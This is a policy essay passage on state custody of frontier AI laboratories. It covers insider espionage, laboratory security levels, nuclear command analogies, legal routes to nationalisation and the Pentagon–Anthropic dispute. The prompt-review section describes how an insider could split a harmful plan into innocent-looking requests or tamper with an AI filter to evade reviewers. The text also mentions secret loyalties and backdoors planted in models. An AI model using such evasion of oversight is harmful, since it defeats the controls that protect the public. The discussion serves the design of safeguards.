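Eight months later, an American source inside the foreign service reports that the service got the method from someone who met one of its officers in Lisbon that spring. The FBI tells the laboratory's head of security, who has a clearance. The company employs 2,000 people, but its records show that only 60 knew the method and that five of those were on leave the week of the meeting. Border records, which the company cannot see, put one of the five, Tomas, in Portugal. The FBI gets a court order, listens to his calls and hears him arrange another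 meeting.

The FBI could arrest an insider recruited by a foreign service, though a trial might expose the intelligence source. The FBI could instead have the laboratory quietly move him to harmless work, or persuade him to hand over a false method that would waste the foreign service's time and computing power.

The government knew about Lisbon and the company knew who had worked on the method, so each needed the other's information. The search would have been much slower if the company had let all 2,000 employees read about the method. In this example, as in many real cases, investigators found the spy only after the first theft, and they could not get the method back.

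### The evidence that laboratories are penetrated

Harris and Harris claim that China has penetrated every leading laboratory, and they advise the United States to assume that China already knows the laboratories' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its own leading companies. A former senior intelligence official told them that China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students.

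The former official's Google story is the only one of these claims that describes particular thefts, and readers cannot check it. Such sources may know things they cannot publish, and spies try to leave no trace. Rapid progress by Chinese companies is also weak evidence of theft, because it could have come from their own research. Harris and Harris themselves credit DeepSeek with three simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published them.

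However, in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to question Claude and train their own models on its answers. This is mild evidence that the companies didn't have Claude's weights, since it would be a laborious way to copy a model whose weights they already had. It doesn't rule out a theft, because an intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself.

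The public record is thin:

| Case | What is publicly known | Evidence of foreign recruitment at a frontier laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2014–15 | A jury convicted one employee of acting as a Saudi agent; Alzabarah fled | Strong evidence of recruitment, but Twitter was not an AI laboratory |
| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding copied secrets about AI chips and data centres | The judge found too little evidence that he meant to help China's government when he took them |
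| OpenAI, 2023 | A hacker entered the internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology | No; this was a break-in from outside |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An engineer allegedly hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room | Possibly; prosecutors have not charged him with spying for a foreign state |

The 2026 case shows how hard recruitment is to recognise. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineer had studied at MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him on WhatsApp and was recruiting him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) quotes one alleged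 message from May: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Offering an engineer a job is legal, and the same messages could come from an employer or an intelligence service.

Other evidence in the case is just as ambiguous. Prosecutors say that a Saudi military officer booked flights out of the country for the engineer's wife and son. His lawyer says the officer is the wife's brother-in-law, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and told Tucker that it had evidence of plans to plant more, but *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the recorder as a $14 development board. A cheap device might suggest an amateur, but a government might also choose one so that it could deny involvement.

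By late November, the defence was arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. The judge, who had earlier ordered the engineer held until trial, allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the government has since asked a judge to revoke it.

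In the Department of Justice announcement of the arrest, the FBI's director called the protection of American superintelligence work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. He did not say how many laboratories foreign services had entered. Some services have probably succeeded, but the public evidence does not yet support Gladstone's claim about all the laboratories.

### Chinese researchers and the China Initiative

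Harris and Harris also claim that Chinese intelligence targets people of Chinese ethnicity, including American citizens, as a matter of national policy. Several former defence and intelligence officers told them that ethnicity mattered more than nationality. This claim is contested, and officials could do a lot of harm by acting on it crudely. Even if it is accurate, it is not evidence of how often recruiters succeed. China also recruits Americans with no family ties there, such as Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer convicted in 2018.

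The United States has already tried a programme focused on China. The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and ended it in February 2022. The department never published a full definition of which cases belonged to it. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases against about 150 defendants:

- Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.
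- About a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.
- Nearly a third concerned "research integrity", usually an academic's alleged failure to disclose ties to China.
- About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. That share understates the prosecutors' success rate, because many of the others were in China, out of reach of American courts.

The initiative caught some real spies and thieves. Its cases included those of Xu Yanjun and of Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole secret formulas for drink-can coatings and was sentenced to 14 years in prison for economic espionage and other crimes. The cases against academics went much worse. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, after the FBI had watched him for almost two years. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT after concluding that he had not been required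 to disclose the ties in question.

Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the programme, said he had found no sign that prosecutors chose defendants by ethnicity, but accepted that it had created a harmful impression of bias. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin in the United States and found that 61% had thought about leaving.

Such fear is also bad for counterintelligence, which depends on people reporting suspicious approaches. The GE engineer who helped catch Xu was born in China. A researcher in his position who expects the FBI to treat him as a suspect has good reason to keep quiet, which leaves the foreign officer as the only person offering to help him.

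### Guarding what people know

Methods are harder to guard than weights, partly because staff carry them in their heads. Methods also exist in code, documents and chat messages, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be impossible to isolate them on a few guarded servers. Some of the most valuable methods are also the easiest to explain. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a ten-minute conversation between experts could convey an insight that makes training ten times as efficient.

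A stolen training method also stays useful for longer than stolen weights. Weights give the thief one model, which soon becomes outdated, but a good method can improve every model he builds afterwards. He still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, so methods are worth most to a rival state or a large company.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's five security levels to protect methods. The lower two levels consist of ordinary cybersecurity, and the upper three add increasingly strict rules for staff.

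| Level | The attack it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider acting alone | Screening of new hires, software that flags unusual behaviour, spot checks |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Duty to report relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, compulsory holidays so that a stand-in may notice something odd, searches on leaving |
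| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | Clearances or something equivalent, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

The central idea is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no single insider can learn everything. At level 4 the computers enforce the divisions, which limits what even a planted spy can take. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. This rule is awkward for AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

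The specialists largely agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive and disruptive, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them. People from traditional cybersecurity also doubted the need for soundproof or shielded rooms, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential. The recorder at OpenAI supports the intelligence agencies' view that meeting rooms need protection as well as servers.

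*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly level 3 in mid-2026 and notes that Anthropic has begun adopting some level 4 measures, including a list of the only programs its machines may run and limits on how fast data can leave its network. The article also describes three lapses at Anthropic, none of which required a foreign intelligence service. In March a badly configured website revealed Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release.

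### A sprint to the highest level

Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's studies, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the government spend two to three years developing what a laboratory would need to withstand the most capable states. The aim is to have the tools ready in case they are needed, without forcing anyone to use them immediately.

Under SL5, as RAND described it in 2024, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users, and nobody approaches them unsupervised. Eight independent layers of security protect the weights, and guards protect the executives and staff who handle sensitive material. RAND presented SL5 as a benchmark, not a formal standard, and the SL5 Task Force has since been working to turn it into something engineers can build to. Serving customers from such a system is still an unsolved problem because a model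 that answers the public needs some link to the outside world.

Nevo proposes giving most of the work to existing agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Pentagon's vetting agency would design screening for laboratory staff. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would run mock attacks on important AI systems every three months, sometimes using an insider's login. Intelligence agencies would collect information on plots against AI companies, share it with the companies and speed up clearances for employees who need to read it. Banerjee and Aarne similarly propose a centre where developers and security agencies would exchange warnings.

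Nevo agrees with Harris and Harris that competition discourages companies from spending enough on security, and adds that companies bear only part of the harm when their security fails. A backdoor that a foreign state hid in a model for use in wartime might do the developer no harm in peacetime. Public money and binding rules could address both problems without state custody.

The plan comes closest to custody in its proposal for highly secure data centres. These would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own them while private partners helped to run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The first sites would be small pilots that run finished models but do not train them. A company could in principle rent space in one of these data centres and keep control of its model, but the government would still have considerable power over its tenant because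 it would own the building and decide who may enter.

The government already offers some help. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told security agencies to work with developers against threats, including insiders, and the president's June 2026 memorandum offered partnerships to willing companies. In the OpenAI case, the FBI arrested the engineer nine days after staff found the recorder. These arrangements depend on companies asking for help, and a company that has hired a spy may not want its investors to know. A law requiring laboratories to report suspected foreign approaches would address this without state custody.

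Custody would make the harshest measures easier to impose. Engineers might accept on-site housing and phone inspections on a national project, but they would probably leave a private employer that demanded the same while its rivals did not. If Congress imposed those terms on all the leading laboratories, engineers would have fewer places to go. Custody's remaining advantage would be that the government could act faster on a secret warning, though a rule on suspending access could partly match that speed.

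### One project or several

Supporters of a centralised project argue that it would be easier to defend because a spy would have fewer ways in. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) partly agrees, since one project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for each, and close access to government expertise. However, the number of people and buildings to protect depends on the project's total size, and a government that merged three laboratories to beat China might also hire many more staff.

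The chance that a foreign service recruits an insider rises with the number of people who have access to important secrets. As a rough calculation, if three laboratories each have 400 such people and the service has a 1 in 2,000 chance of recruiting each of them, the chance that it recruits at least one is about 45%. If a merged project has 3,000 such people and vets them no better, the chance rises to about 78%. The project would have to cut the risk per person to 1 in 5,000 to get back to 45%. Better vetting might achieve that, but nobody has measured its effect.

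The calculation also treats every theft as equally harmful. A spy in a project that merged three competing companies could learn the best methods of all three, rather than just one company's, unless strict compartments kept those methods apart. Such compartments would reduce the benefit of merging.

A single project might also attract heavier and earlier attacks. China might read its creation as proof that AI would decide the contest between the two countries, and assign its best spies to stealing from it. Critics reply that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, so better security should reduce the danger. Forethought concludes that centralisation would probably make theft harder, but that a stronger motive to steal, particularly on China's part, might cancel out the gain. Centralisation would be more useful against criminals and weaker states, which cannot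 increase their efforts as much.

The best reply from supporters of a single project is that several laboratories are only as secure as the weakest of them. If three companies have similar models, a thief can ignore the two with good security and steal from the third. This is a serious objection to the present voluntary system. A compulsory standard would weaken the objection if the government had the resources to help several laboratories meet the standard at once. Laboratories can copy the design of a secure data centre, but experienced counterintelligence officers and sources inside Chinese intelligence are scarce, and the officers would have to divide their time among several companies.

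## Democratic authority and the chain of command

Better vetting, longer sentences and help from the FBI would all leave a laboratory's chief executive in command of its models. Many supporters of state custody object to that command however loyal the executive may be. Their argument runs:

1. Force that could decide who governs a country should answer to its elected government.
2. The most advanced AI will be force of that kind.
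3. Therefore no private executive or board should command it.

Few people in a democracy would dispute that the government should control armies and nuclear weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls it an enormous achievement that governments have the biggest guns, because people can then settle their disputes in court. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon, at least at first, and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He considers company control of such a system, rather than government control, to be the radical proposal.

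He describes his case as Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lasting institutions over ones reformers had just designed. The American armed forces could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, but laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept them from doing so. Nobody tries to control nuclear weapons by giving several companies their own arsenals.

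The second premise is still a forecast. A company that turned its best model on the government in late 2026 could do a lot of damage to computer networks, but it would still have to face the police and the army. Customers would also be using the same model to write software and letters, and it is hard to put only the military uses under government command when every use runs on the same weights. Even if both premises hold, they show only that the system must answer to an elected government, as the owner of a nuclear power plant already does by obeying the government's rules.

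The appeal to old institutions is also weaker than it looks. Generals can refuse an order because a commander needs them to carry it out, but an army of AI systems might obey him without them. Harris and Harris accept that the constitution's checks have lasted, but think the founders never designed them for power on this scale. They warn that a political appointee with a four-year job could become more powerful than any leader in history. That appointee's agency would also be new, so Burke would probably have been as wary of it as of a start-up.

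### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

Aschenbrenner contrasts these institutions with AI companies' special governance arrangements, which he says collapsed at their first test. He almost certainly means OpenAI in November 2023.

A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had money at stake as well as loyalties. Within five days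 the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

A law firm that later reviewed the affair found that the directors had acted within their powers, that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal, and that the directors had dismissed him because they no longer trusted him, not because they feared for the safety of the products. The crisis is therefore good evidence that directors with clear legal authority could not enforce a decision against the staff and the main investor, but poor evidence that a dangerous leader got his job back. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the new board's function was to "pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. If AI takes over the employees' work, their threats to resign will be less effective, and whoever controls the computers may win the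 next such dispute.

The American government has done better in a comparable test. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly challenged his policy. MacArthur was far more popular than Truman, but he gave up his command and the army obeyed his successor. This supports Aschenbrenner, although here a superior was removing a subordinate. American institutions have much less experience of removing a president. The House of Representatives has impeached three, and the Senate has never convicted one.

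### What "legitimate" could mean

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares possible projects to build advanced AI. It calls a project legitimate if people can and do widely accept it as fair, appropriate or right, and it spreads the benefits broadly. In arguments about custody, "legitimate" often means something narrower. The table applies four common meanings to a private laboratory and to a project a president runs in secret.

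| Meaning | Private laboratory | Secret presidential project |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful appointment: the leader got the job by legal rules | Yes, under company law | Yes, if the president has the legal power to start the project and choose its director |
| Accountability: voters can judge and remove those responsible | Only indirectly, through the laws that bind the company | Barely; voters can remove a president, but not over something they know nothing about |
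| Limits: someone independent can stop a forbidden order | Courts and regulators can, if they find out | On paper; judges and most of Congress would not know |
| Consent: the people affected have agreed, including those abroad | No | No |

Lawful appointment is the only test that a secret project clearly meets, and a private laboratory meets it too. An open project could do much better, because Congress could create it by law, the Senate could confirm its director, and an independent inspector could report on it, though people abroad would still have no say. The legitimacy argument therefore supports a project that Congress sets up in public, but gives very little support to one that a president starts alone.

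Secrecy can even leave the president with little to decide. Truman became president in April 1945 and received his first full briefing on the atomic bomb two weeks later. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the memo Truman read that day, in which General Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb against Japan. In July Groves drafted the order to the air force, and the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it. Truman could have stopped the bombing, but he did not start the process that produced the order. He took control of any further use only in August, after the bombs had fallen.

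A Pentagon project today could not stay hidden from all of Congress. But for the most sensitive secret programmes, the law lets the defense secretary brief only the senior members of a few committees, who cannot tell their colleagues or voters what they heard.

Polls can measure part of what Belfield means by acceptance. In one Fox News poll, only 11% of American voters wanted the president to oversee AI, while 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Voters do not trust the companies much either. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% considered big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future and 47% big government. In 2019, 58% had considered government the greater threat and 35% the companies.

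Many Americans also doubt that government would do the job well. CBS News found that majorities in every age group did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, so trust in the government may depend partly on who is running it. These polls were about oversight and regulation, which most people would probably distinguish from commanding a weapon, but they give no sign that the public wants a president to take over the technology.

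### Who can order a nuclear launch

Harris and Harris take the nuclear chain of command as a model for preventing any one person from using superintelligence unchecked. This is an odd choice, because the US president alone can order a nuclear attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

For missiles based on land, a launch would go roughly as follows:

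1. The president talks to whichever advisers he can reach and wants to hear. He picks a plan from a book of prepared strikes or, if there is time, asks for a new one.
2. He proves who he is to the Pentagon's command centre with a code from a card known as the "biscuit".
3. The command centre sends the launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters.
4. Each crew compares the codes in the message with codes from its own safe.
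5. The two officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to launch.

At one Cold War control centre now maintained by the National Park Service, the switches were 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both keys alone. Similar rules cover maintenance and storage. Under U.S. Air Force regulations, nobody may be alone where they could tamper with a nuclear weapon, and each team member must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised act promptly.

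These rules are very good at stopping insiders at the bottom of the chain, and they stop conscientious ones as well as rogue ones. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six of a squadron's ten officers refused to take part. Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* explains that the crew screening programme removes both people who might launch without orders and people who might hesitate to turn the key when ordered.

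Crews in underground bunkers cannot tell whether an order is lawful, because they do not know why the president gave it. Any refusal would have to come from senior officers at the command centre or from the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Robert Kehler, who once held that job, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked the president why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all, and that he found it implausible that officers would carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

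The law also permits a great deal in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans. He worried little about a president ordering an attack out of nowhere, and more about an erratic president in a war. Aschenbrenner expects the AI project to run in something close to wartime conditions, when officers would have the least reason to call an order illegal.

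Harris and Harris dispute that a nuclear launch order always starts with the president. They write that base commanders or similar officers can have delegated authority to launch in some circumstances, and suggest that an AI project could likewise let junior staff make certain narrow, urgent decisions. President Eisenhower did delegate launch authority to some commanders in the 1950s, but Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service say that only the president can give the order today.

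### From launch codes to prompts

The operators of a nuclear weapon can do little more than aim it and decide whether to fire, whereas users can give an AI model any instruction they can put into words. Harris and Harris ask how a national project would validate the prompts that staff give to its most dangerous models. They also ask which decisions should need several independent approvals, and how the project could remove a compromised leader through a procedure that the leader could not also compromise.

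They leave most of this open but make some proposals. Once a model becomes persuasive enough, nobody should query it alone, presumably because it might talk a lone user into something. Overseers should speak to researchers directly, since some laboratories use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. Staff should have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they do.

A two-person rule for prompts would work only if the second person could recognise a harmful prompt, whereas a missile officer only has to match a code. Someone plotting to win over a group of senators might ask a model for their voting records on Monday, their debts on Wednesday and some draft letters on Friday. Each request would look like ordinary research, so the reviewer would need to see them all together and guess their purpose.

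Reviewers would also have a huge number of prompts to read. Suppose a project has 1,000 staff who each send 200 a day. At one minute per prompt, reviewing them all would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days, and AI agents that prompt one another would multiply the workload. If an automated filter sent reviewers only one prompt in 200, about 21 people could spend ten minutes on each. But the filter would itself be an AI system, and an insider who could tamper with it could keep his own prompts from reaching the reviewers.

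A more workable check would focus on the few actions that change who controls the system, such as copying or altering the weights, removing a model's safety training, turning off the logs, or giving one user a large share of the chips. Two people from offices with different bosses would have to approve each action. Missile crews lack that independence, since they all answer to the president.

A large training run is more like a missile launch than a prompt is, because developers carry out few such runs and each takes months. Belfield suggests that companies might first have to notify the government of a run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as they already do for rocket launches. To catch undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might mean that the chip was busy with secret training, and the auditor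 could detect the delay without seeing what the chip was working on.

This would not reveal a bad purpose inside an approved run, and an insider could add a secret loyalty afterwards with much less training. The approvers would therefore have to examine the data and code for small runs too, then use tamper-proof records to confirm that the developer had trained exactly the model they approved. A government inspector could be one of the approvers at a private laboratory, so the state would not need to take command. In a state project, the inspector would need to be independent of the people running it.

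### Competition, public laboratories and alliances

Adam Thierer thinks elected officials should not control AI at all. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes everything from full nationalisation to the government shareholdings that Trump administration officials had discussed with AI companies. He argues that officials would pick winners and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. He uses airline regulation as an example. President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the agency that regulated airlines, and Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the agency so thoroughly that Congress should abolish it.

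Thierer's argument about speech bears most directly on democratic authority. People increasingly use AI to find information and to write, so a government that controlled the models could influence what citizens learn about it. He notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their reporting on the Iran war. If officials pressured AI companies in the same way, voters would judge the government using information it had shaped, and elections would be a weaker check on it.

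This is a good reason to keep chatbots out of government hands, but it doesn't settle who should command a system that could defeat an army. Thierer would rely on competition between models to guard against concentrated power, which works only while several companies have similar abilities. He would accept taxes and generally applicable regulations, which leave room for the vetting and inspection rules that other writers want.

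In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders worry more about shareholders than about officials. They argue that if the two companies fail in the financial markets, the government should turn their research arms into national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres, much as some towns run their water supply. The models would be open to inspection, and researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels.

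Of these plans, Schneier and Sanders's would give voters the most information to judge by. However, they regard artificial general intelligence as a fanciful goal and want the laboratories to build useful products instead. They therefore do not need to say who would command a decisive weapon, and their plan would be hard to combine with one.

Belfield prefers a project that would also seek the consent of people abroad. The United States would lead it in partnership with allied democracies, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and with the main AI and chip companies. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get limited access to the technology. The allies would have some bargaining power, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies make essential equipment and chips. A leader planning to misuse the system would also find it harder to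 hide the plan from several governments than from one.

Belfield ranks this partnership above both a private and a purely American project on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. He ranks it behind an American project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one on legitimacy looks generous, because he expects the American government to make the final decisions. Its partners would only be consulted and could protest mainly by withdrawing. People in countries outside the alliance would have no voice.

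Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes giving the partners actual votes. This short paper, which its author presents as unfinished, considers what should happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it was effectively a world government. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A government project has no stronger domestic authority above it. Forethought still prefers a government-led project because democracies have at least some experience governing political power. It wants several democracies to share control so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

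Each country would have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small states did not get far more influence per person than large ones. Forethought rejects one vote per person because a country might be able to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, when the members would negotiate a new one. Countries outside it would get a large share of the benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty. Without those promises, they might steal the weights or attack the data centres.

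Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance, and he cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly promised to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. Britain consented before the bombing of Hiroshima. A year after the war, Congress, unaware of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology.

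## How a government could take over a laboratory

Private companies own the leading American laboratories, so every plan for state custody has to begin with a transfer of control. The government has several legal routes, which differ in how much control they provide and in whether the president can use them without Congress.

| Route | What the government gets | What it does not get | Does the president need Congress? |
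|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Use of a model, on terms the company accepts | A say in how the company runs its other work | Only for the money |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for its orders, and information about the industry | Ownership or management of the company | No, while the Act is in force |
| Export controls | Power to stop foreigners receiving the technology | Use of the technology | No |
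| Buying shares | Votes, or special rights that the company agrees to | Anything the owners refuse to sell | For the money, and probably for the authority |
| Seizure with compensation | Command of the company or its assets | The staff's willingness to work | Almost certainly |
| New act of Congress | Whatever the act provides, within the constitution | Freedom from the duty to pay for what it takes | Yes |

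### What each route can do

A government contract can make staff vetting, guarded buildings and inspections conditions of payment, but the company can turn the contract down or let it expire.

The Defense Production Act was written in 1950 for heavy industry. Besides the priority ratings that the USCC wanted to use, it lets the government lend money to suppliers and demand information from them. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

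It is much less clear that the Act could force a laboratory to change a model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its established terms of sale. A laboratory could argue that a model without its usual limits is a product it has never sold. Such an order would also be hard to write. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, points out that officials can specify a ventilator but cannot cleanly specify what a training run should produce.

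The Act originally also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A narrower power remains in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. This power covers "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether an AI model is either.

Congress could settle these questions with a new law, as it has for other industries. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a wartime statute, and Congress then fixed the rent the government would pay their owners. The government returned the railways in 1920. In 1946 Congress went further and made the government the only lawful owner of nuclear material.

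### The steel-seizure case

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills without approval from Congress. The companies' own managers would keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and the majority did not think that being commander-in-chief in wartime gave him the power to take private property at home.

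Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under that test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has decided against it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, and had rejected the idea. A president who seized an AI laboratory by decree would face a similar problem, because a court could treat the lapse of the requisition power as a decision by Congress that presidents should not have it.

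Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, expects shareholders to make the *Youngstown* argument and say that the emergency was not extreme enough to excuse the president acting without Congress. If a court found that the government had proper authority, he thinks the seizure would probably stand and the dispute would then be over the price.

The steel companies got their mills back within two months, in working order. A laboratory might win in court just as quickly, but by then officials could have copied the weights and read the research notes. A judge could order them to delete the copies, though the company would have no good way to check that they had.

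Other parts of the Constitution limit even Congress. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property the government takes, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. A laboratory could therefore claim payment for its algorithmic secrets as well as its buildings. The same amendment requires fair procedure, and the First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its opinions. Some lawyers think that forcing a developer to change what its model will write could also violate the First Amendment, though that is untested.

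### What a laboratory would cost

Anthropic was the first major AI laboratory to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so its flotation in November 2026 gives an unusually direct idea of what buying a laboratory might cost. The shares ended their first day at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) put the value at $1.8 trillion after the same day's trading. Bloomberg's figure is "fully diluted", so it includes shares promised to employees and others but not yet issued. A government that took the whole company would probably have to pay for those as well.

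| What the government takes | Cost at $1.3 trillion | Cost at $1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Every share | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 51% of the shares | $0.66 trillion | $0.92 trillion |
| Every share, if a court adds a 25% premium for control | $1.63 trillion | $2.25 trillion |

The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on its armed forces, and buying just one of the several laboratories outright could cost close to two years of that spending. Google DeepMind would be even harder to buy because it is part of a much larger company that has built DeepMind's models into most of its products.

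A government that bought a laboratory would have to keep spending after the purchase. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for investors, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The share price already reflects those commitments, but a government owner would still have to meet them, using taxes if customers left.

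A far cheaper way might be to seize only the shares that control a laboratory. Porcaro points out that control of Anthropic rests on two special shares that carry no claim on its profits. A trust holds one, which lets it appoint most of the board. The founders' company holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes. The government could seize these two and leave everyone else's shares alone. Porcaro thinks it would owe some compensation, since control has value, but perhaps far less than the company is worth. Ordinary shareholders would have a weak claim, because Anthropic's legal form already allows its directors to put its public mission ahead of their profits.

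He admits that this is speculative. Courts might distrust such a new move, and shareholders would certainly sue. But it is the route best suited to stopping a rogue leader, because it would take command away from the laboratory's leaders and leave the engineers, chips and customers in place. It would do nothing about a spy or saboteur among the staff.

When a government takes property, courts normally value it as if nobody had announced the taking. It is less certain how they would treat a share price that fell because officials had spent months threatening the company. Officials did threaten Anthropic in 2026.

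### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began, mostly from facts that neither side contests. Relations had been good. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic's facilities a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and was using versions of its model, Claude, built for national security work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI made possible.

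On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the military needs a product that the first implies is too dangerous for it to use.

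After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it is unknown whether using it would have worked.

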